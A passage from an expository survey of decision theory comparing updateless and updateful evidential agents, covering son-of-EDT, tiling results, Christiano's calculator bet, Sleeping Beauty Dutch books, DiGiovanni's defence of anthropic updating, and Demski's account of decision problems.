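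Demski replied that stability theorems always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when a rule is stable and how bad it is to need those assumptions. He argued that rewiring oneself in advance and making the same choice later differ only in the "ritual of cognition", Yudkowsky's phrase for the details of how an agent thinks, and that a fair problem depends only on the resulting policy. Finnveden agreed that this assumption would probably defeat his example, but thought it too big to rely on in practice. He asked whether a person deciding how to program an AI has the same correlations as the superintelligence it becomes, facing the same question a thousand years later. He expected the person's choice to correlate mostly with those of other evolved beings, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences.

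Finnveden's argument seems stronger for evidential agents. In the C++ example, the world itself rewards or punishes a way of thinking. Nothing in Alice's world does that, and the difference lies in what her choices are evidence for. An evidential agent cooperates with strangers only because they think in similar ways, so it can hardly dismiss differences in thinking as unfair when they count against its rule. Demski's fallback is that an updateless agent does well enough if it at least picks a reasonable successor where the assumption fails. Demski hopes for a more general theory, but expects it to need some assumption that excludes Finnveden's case.

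### What updateful EDT would turn itself into

"Son-of-EDT" is the agent that an updateful evidential agent would choose to become. Alice's choice shows that it isn't an updateless evidential agent. A parent wants its successor to act on the parent's correlations.

Suppose Alice's choice is some evidence about Bob's after all, and building a cooperative machine raises by d the chance that he builds one. Cooperation costs her $1 and brings in $10d in expectation, so she builds a cooperative machine if d is above 10%. She wants that machine to cooperate even if its own later decisions are unrelated to Bob's. But if the machine later becomes correlated with strangers who never mattered to Alice's choice, she doesn't want it to spend money on them.

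Son-of-EDT also starts from later beliefs. An updateful agent that expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow will modify itself to pay, because before the toss paying is worth $45. If it has already seen heads, doing so is worth −$10, so it won't. An updateless agent with a prior from before the toss pays in both cases.

The successor needs to work out whom to help, and Finnveden found the answer surprising. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice adopts a plan, the chance that Bob adopts the matching plan rises by 50 percentage points. Bob's choice is evidence about Carol's in the same way, and Carol's about Alice's, but there are no other links. If Alice pays Bob, that is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice pays Carol, that is evidence that Bob pays Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Alice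 should therefore help Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers, even though her own choice is not evidence about Carol's.

Now suppose that each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and that for ten cents anyone can find out which. Alice has three plans worth considering:

| Alice's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
| Check her own link to Bob, and pay Carol if it is real | $0.15 |
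| Check Carol's link to her, and pay Carol if it is real | $0.90 |

If Alice checks her own link to Bob, the matching plan has Bob check his link to Carol, and half the time he then pays nobody. If she checks Carol's link to her, the matching plan has Bob check Alice's link to him. He finds that link real, and pays her, in exactly the cases where her plan made a difference.

So son-of-EDT keeps learning about the links its parent had when it made its choice, but it must not take into account what the parent chose. Once Alice's choice is known, Carol's choice can no longer be evidence about it, and the reason for paying Carol disappears. Finnveden thinks that, as long as nobody predicts anybody, the successor can safely update on anything except the parent's choice and its effects, but he doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this.

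An updateful agent that can't modify itself may have to avoid information instead. New evidence could leave its later self correlated with strangers and acting for their benefit. It could also reveal which party to a bargain holds all the power, which would remove that party's reason to honour the bargain.

People who build an AI are in Alice's position because they too are choosing a successor. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* uses this to question the stability argument for updateless decision theory. An updateless agent with a very broad prior will make sacrifices for universes that its builders already know are not their own, which the essay likens to paying those universes a tax. Even a perfect stability theorem would show only that the agent keeps its rule once it has it. The builders could avoid many of these sacrifices by giving the agent a prior that includes what they know, but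 they would then be choosing a successor as an updateful parent does.

### Doing without perfect foresight

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note online by June 2026, tries to repair the chess-move assumption. Its author signs as Ed, a PhD student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, whose paper *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) matches an entry on Ed's list of projects.

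The note first allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent prefers rewiring by at most ε. In the example above, the agent values its later choice at $8 instead of $10, so it would pay at most $2 to wire in the answer.

The agent then faces the same kind of problem repeatedly and learns by testing hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended pair of responses and a promised payoff. Its average error approaches zero over the rounds. It can still occasionally make a large mistake, but if the best pair beats every other by a fixed margin, the share of rounds in which it picks a worse pair also approaches zero. The agent may misjudge both which response is best and how good it is. The note shows that these errors also average out, provided the agent's beliefs meet certain conditions on learning.

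That still leaves action coordination. The note secures it by assuming that one response to o is best whatever the agent does at o′, and that the agent's responses to the two observations are independent. The independence matters, as an example in the note shows:

| Response to o | With response c at o′ | With response d at o′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Response a is better in both columns. But if doing a is conclusive evidence that the agent does d at o′, and doing b is conclusive evidence that it does c, an evidential agent values a at 0.2 and b at 0.8. Assuming that the two responses are independent prevents this, but it is an odd assumption to make about an evidential agent. In the two-button problem, a correlation between the presses led the single-response agent to press green.

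The note describes two ways to drop the independence assumption. The agent can check that its chosen response to o is the best one to pair with every possible response to o′. Its rule is then stable, but it may settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. Or it can commit itself to trying every pair of ordinary responses repeatedly, but less and less often. It then finds the best pair without assuming anything about how the responses fit together. It never has to try an irreversible rewiring, because fine-grained fairness lets it test the harmless double instead.

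Exploration was an obstacle to an earlier proof, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. That proof fails if the agent ever acts at random, because the agent then doesn't always do what it thinks best. But the proof also needs well-defined expectations for acts the agent wouldn't otherwise perform. The 2026 note gets around this by making random acts so rare that the loss from them averages out to zero. This requires the agent to face the problem indefinitely, with a stable average payoff for each pair of responses, so it doesn't help an agent that chooses only once. Random acts can also break the link between an agent's habits and a predictor's forecast, as they did in Newcomb's problem.

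All of these results keep fine-grained fairness, so they make the chess-move assumption more realistic without answering Finnveden. They also assume that the parent agent and its rewired successor share one logical inductor. If the successor ran its own, it would choose using different market prices from the parent's, and the note leaves open how the parent should value those choices.

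## Whether an evidential theorist should ignore what has been observed

Christiano argues that an evidential agent counts the same evidence twice if it updates on what it sees and then compares its acts by conditional expected utility. He offers this as a reason for evidential agents to become updateless, and the argument doesn't involve predictors or self-modification.

### The calculator bet

An agent thinks a mathematical statement X is as likely to be true as false. It checks X on a calculator that gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and the calculator shows "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. The bet looks bad to someone who is 99% confident of X, because its expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

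Christiano adds four assumptions under which an evidential agent accepts it. The universe is large enough to hold many copies of the agent, say N, each with its own calculator and the same decision to make. The agent has impartial values, so it cares how much the copies win in total, not which of them win. It treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty. And it conditions on its observation before comparing acts.

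Every copy that sees "true" makes the same choice as the agent. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and can win $1 each. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and stand to lose $1,000 each. The total value of betting is then

With updating: 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ 0.88N

Without updating: 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ −4.5N

The updating agent expects to gain 88 cents per copy and accepts the bet. It would risk up to $9,801 to win a dollar, as if it were 99.99% confident.

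The calculator's answer affects this agent's calculation twice, first as evidence about X and again when the agent counts how many copies got the same answer. Christiano thinks an evidential agent can't avoid the second step, because it cares about everyone whose choice matches its own, so he drops the first. Without it, the agent still responds sensibly to the calculator. The weights 0.5 × 0.99 and 0.5 × 0.01 are in the ratio 99 to 1, so the agent accepts exactly the bets that a 99% confident person would. For Christiano, updating is something that happens within a correct evidential calculation, not a step to carry out beforehand.

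The argument works only if the number of matching copies depends on whether X is true. If all the copies shared one calculator, N of them would see "true" or none would, and the updating agent would refuse the bet. It would also refuse if each copy bet on its own private coin toss, because 99% of the bettors would win in any case. A selfish agent refuses because it counts only its own money. Some readers of Christiano's post noticed that the problem also disappears if the copies that see "false" get the mirror-image bet and the agent treats their choices as matching its own. Then 99% of all copies win whether or not X is true.

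### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The copies can also be one person at different times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings occurs if the coin lands heads. "Halfers" think she should keep it at 1/2.

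Suppose that on Sunday Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The first bet is worth $1.50. An evidential thirder assumes that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice at both awakenings, so she values the second at

(1/3) × −19 + (2/3) × 2 × 6 ≈ 1.67

and accepts that too. She then loses $2 however the coin lands. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) traces this sort of mistake to a factor of two that enters twice, once through the thirder's probability for tails and once through the evidential count of awakenings. An evidential halfer counts it only once, values the second bet at −$3.50, and refuses.

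The philosopher Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are safe from all such sets of bets. But the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening, as Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, points out. Conitzer's own case drops that assumption. Beauty wakes on both days. On Monday her room is white or black, depending on one coin. On Tuesday a second coin makes it either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Her gains from accepting every bet are:

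| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| First bet, on Sunday | 22 | −20 |
| Second bet, in each white or black room | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely colour sequences include a white room, and in two of those the other room is black. She is therefore 2/3 confident that the second bet pays, and Conitzer thinks halfers and thirders should agree on that figure. Because the two colours are symmetrical, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. She therefore values the bet at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4 and takes it.

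Her mistake comes from ruling out the sequence "black, then grey". It didn't happen, but it is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. Under the prior, a policy of accepting in both colours is worth −3, so an updateless Beauty takes only the first bet. A causal Beauty does update, but she also avoids the loss because she ignores what she does in black rooms.

Proving a theorem can mislead an evidential agent in the same way. A reader of Christiano's post imagines two independent statements, each with a 50% chance of being true, and calls the claim that both are true X. Half the copies try to prove the first statement and half the second, and each succeeds if its statement is true. Every successful copy can then bet on X, winning $1 or losing, say, $1.50. A copy that has proved its statement is 50% confident of X. If X is true, the copies who worked on the other statement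 win too, so each pair of copies seems to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.25 on average. Calculated from the prior, the same policy loses an average of $0.25 per pair. The agent has to regard itself as correlated with copies that proved something else, which the calculator bet did not require. The reader thinks the case against updating on proofs is somewhat weaker than the case against updating on observations, partly because situations like this one are rarer.

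### Caring about other possible selves

None of this yet implies that an agent should pay a counterfactual mugger. In the discussion under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the essay's author notes that an updating evidential agent doesn't double count in a small world with no copies of itself. Updating then only rescales the values of the agent's acts and doesn't change its choice, unless an act matters in worlds that the observation has ruled out. Acts do matter in such worlds in counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb, which Christiano tentatively treats as disagreements about values or personal identity.

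He imagines an agent that splits into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. While neither copy knows which one it is, even a selfish copy presses, because its expected gain is 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50. Each copy then learns which one it is. If A cares only about the copy that has seen what it has seen, it now keeps its dollar, whereas an updateless A still presses because it still cares about B.

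This account explains why selfish agents would make themselves updateless. Any two agents can gain by promising to value each other's welfare, and A and B should find it unusually easy to agree on terms because they started out identical.

If both copies only want to maximise happiness, and both exist, they have nothing to disagree about. The case is harder when only one of them exists. Christiano suspects that the difficulty comes from the word "exist". If B receives money according to what A decides, it is unclear in what sense A doesn't exist. This suspicion is reasonable if the predictor simulates the agent, but a predictor that relies on the agent's nationality doesn't contain anything that could be A.

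The account also requires deciding how much to care about each possible self, which is as hard as choosing a prior. When a coin flip determines which self is real, caring about the other self as much as before seeing the result has the same effect on choices as keeping the coin's original probability.

### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) replies to arguments like these on behalf of evidential agents that update. "Anthropic" updating means learning about the world from one's own place in it, for example from the fact that "I" am the one who sees "true". Three rules for it are common:

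- Under the self-indication assumption, the agent shifts its confidence towards a world in proportion to how many observers there see what it sees.
- Under the usual self-sampling assumption, it goes by the share of observers who see it.
- Under a minimal version of self-sampling, it rules out only the worlds where nobody sees it.

In the calculator bet, the first two rules give the agent 99% confidence in X. The third leaves the agent's confidence at 50%, because some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true. DiGiovanni defends the first two rules.

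He first denies that an updating Beauty can be exploited in any sense that should trouble her. If she can commit herself on Sunday, her own theory tells her to commit to taking only the first bet. If she didn't commit, she wakes up thinking that tails is likely, and she judges the second bet to be good whether or not she took the first. The sure loss belongs to a plan that she can no longer choose. He would also commit in advance to paying a counterfactual mugger, but thinks that an agent "born into" the problem, after the coin has landed against it, has no reason to pay. He accepts that an evidential agent pays once it holds the XOR letter, and points out that it could have committed earlier to refusing.

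DiGiovanni defends holding a belief while committing oneself not to act on it, which may seem odd. He argues that EDT ranks the acts available at the time, and that a commitment makes some acts unavailable. He cites as a precedent Brian Hedden's theory of "time-slice rationality", in which a person's rationality depends on their state of mind at a given moment and their choices need not be consistent over time.

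Christiano says that the standard arguments for updating are about how to bet, so they can't show that an agent should update before working out how to bet. DiGiovanni's second reply is that beliefs don't need to be justified by betting. Someone who only ever made one decision and could never be exploited would still have reasons to believe some things and not others. Christiano lets simplicity count in favour of a prior, so it seems arbitrary to exclude similar considerations when choosing an update rule. And if an agent should avoid anthropic updating only when it is both evidential and altruistic, its beliefs about the world will depend on its decision theory and on how much it cares about others, which DiGiovanni finds bizarre.

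He sets out the view about method behind this in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). A strong feeling that we shouldn't take a bet is not itself a reason against taking it. The feeling may point to a reason, but we then have to find that reason and judge it on its own merits.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a belief because it leads to a foolish bet. But an updateless agent can be 99% sure of X and still choose by the prior. DiGiovanni recognises this when he says that anthropic rules make no difference to updateless EDT. To defend updateful choice, he also needs the premise that an agent should maximise expected value according to its present beliefs. He finds this premise intuitive in its own right, and admits that he can't refute someone who starts from the opposite principle.

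DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update brings losses of its own. Ten people wait in separate cubicles while a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Anyone in red may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone in red who follows the minimal rule and cares only about their own money stays at 50% for heads, because somebody was going to be in red either way, and so values the deal at $2. But before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting had an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. With the self-indication assumption, the same person would be 10/11 confident of tails and would refuse.

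This example and Conitzer's count against combining EDT with the minimal rule, but not against the updateless rules, which use that earlier calculation and refuse both bad bets.

Anthropic updating has strange results too. Another comment on Christiano's post describes an agent that wants only to maximise donations to a charity and has $10, which it can donate now or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. Suppose it plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind. By the self-indication assumption, it is now about 91% confident of winning, because a win would produce so many minds like its own. It therefore values the ticket at about $91 to the charity, although the ticket's expected value under the prior is only $1.

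Dai raised a different worry with DiGiovanni. If agents tend to make themselves updateless, most agents in the universe will have stopped updating long ago, and it would be strange for updating to be correct but so rare. DiGiovanni doesn't find this strange, because those agents had predecessors who committed them to being updateless and he didn't. Dai replied that a person could treat the lack of an earlier commitment as an accident and act as though they had made it. DiGiovanni thinks that would be correcting a mistake from a point of view he doesn't occupy.

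### One question or two

DiGiovanni's Beauty approves of one plan on Sunday and acts against it on Monday. Some philosophers see no conflict in this, because they think choosing a policy and choosing an act are different questions with different answers. Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations, and finds a similar view in MacAskill.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. He reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts, and functional decision theory as a proposal about which procedure to run. Which procedure does best depends on the world. In a world that burns functional decision theorists at the stake, an agent does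 better by following a different procedure.

MacAskill suggests that the right act, character or set of rules is in each case the one that maximises expected utility. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. An evidential theorist could likewise say that paying is the right response to the termite letter, but that the best policy is to refuse.

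The essay on "commitment theory" makes a similar division. It proposes that we commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, and accepts that some of the resulting acts are irrational. It also argues that MacAskill's standard favours payers only if people assess their character early enough. Someone who first considers their character after the mugger's coin has landed against them will judge every possible character by what they now believe, and will see nothing good in being a payer. Dai objected to the essay's concession that some of the acts it recommends are irrational. He wants to keep looking for an account of rationality under which we should simply do what is rational, before settling for one that tells us to make our future selves irrational.

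A related choice arises in games with forgetful players. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) contrasts measuring a player's gains from before the game with measuring them from the player's current position. The later standpoint may suit humans, who care about their current selves, but the paper argues that the earlier one is better for AI systems and teams. The earlier one also has a technical advantage, because a choice in a situation that never arises doesn't affect a plan's value from the start of the game, whereas a player who reasons from inside that situation has to form beliefs given something impossible.

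The two theories maximise different things, but an agent in front of the mugger must still either hand over the money or keep it. Even if one verdict concerns its policy and the other its act, the agent has to decide which to follow.

### What counts as a decision problem

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that the two-questions view relies on too narrow a notion of a decision problem. An adviser meets an agent at a "decision-point", which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires at that moment and the acts open to it. A decision procedure maps each decision-point to an act. Demski instead treats a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The function can call the procedure at several decision-points but has no access to its code. We then score the procedure by the average utility of the worlds returned.

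It would be unfair to lie to an agent about its situation and then blame its theory for the outcome. Demski therefore proposes a condition called "observation calibration". Each time the problem calls the agent's decision procedure, it supplies an observation. The agent's probabilities must then match the true probabilities given that observation and given that the agent uses that procedure. Transparent Newcomb can meet this condition for any procedure. The smoking-gene problem can't meet it for a causal agent, because if every agent of that type smokes, the problem's statistics are false of them. Demski usually counts such a mismatch in a theory's favour, since agents who follow the theory can never face the problem as described.

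The condition applies to real observations, but it still allows problems in which the procedure is consulted about an observation that never occurs, such as a full box that the predictor only imagines. Demski compares it with a stricter condition, under which an agent that seems to see a full box must also know how likely it is to be imaginary. That gives an updateful agent the information it needs to choose well, as in the argument about being the predictor's copy. Demski prefers the looser condition because it seems to cover more problems. If we accept it and score procedures by their averages, the procedures that leave the small box in transparent Newcomb and pay the counterfactual mugger do best. We then assess only the procedure, and an act is just what the procedure returns for one observation.

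Demski concedes several drawbacks. The problem doesn't supply a prior, so each problem has its own best updateless procedure, and no single procedure is best for all of them. Calibration also brings back the problem of acts with probability zero, unless we add small random errors or exempt acts from the condition. Real agents are often badly wrong about their circumstances, and conditioning doesn't guarantee that they will ever become calibrated. Demski would like to replace calibration with guarantees about learning, and admits that the two conditions may cover the same problems after all. David Lewis would have objected to any such requirement, at least about self-knowledge, because he thought decision theory should also guide people who don't fully know themselves.

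The argument depends most on the premise that an agent should be scored by its average performance. Someone who designs an agent has an obvious reason to care about that average, and with this premise the case for choosing policies is strong. DiGiovanni can reject the premise, because Beauty, once awake, isn't asking how her procedure does on average. Demski's remaining argument is that an agent's decisions share a purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But *Coherent Care* allows that the purpose may be to do well in the real world, whichever one that is. An agent with that purpose can treat the mugger's coin as part of its uncertainty about what matters, and refuse to pay. To show that it should pay anyway, an updateless theorist would have to argue successfully that it ought to care about what happens if the coin lands the other way.
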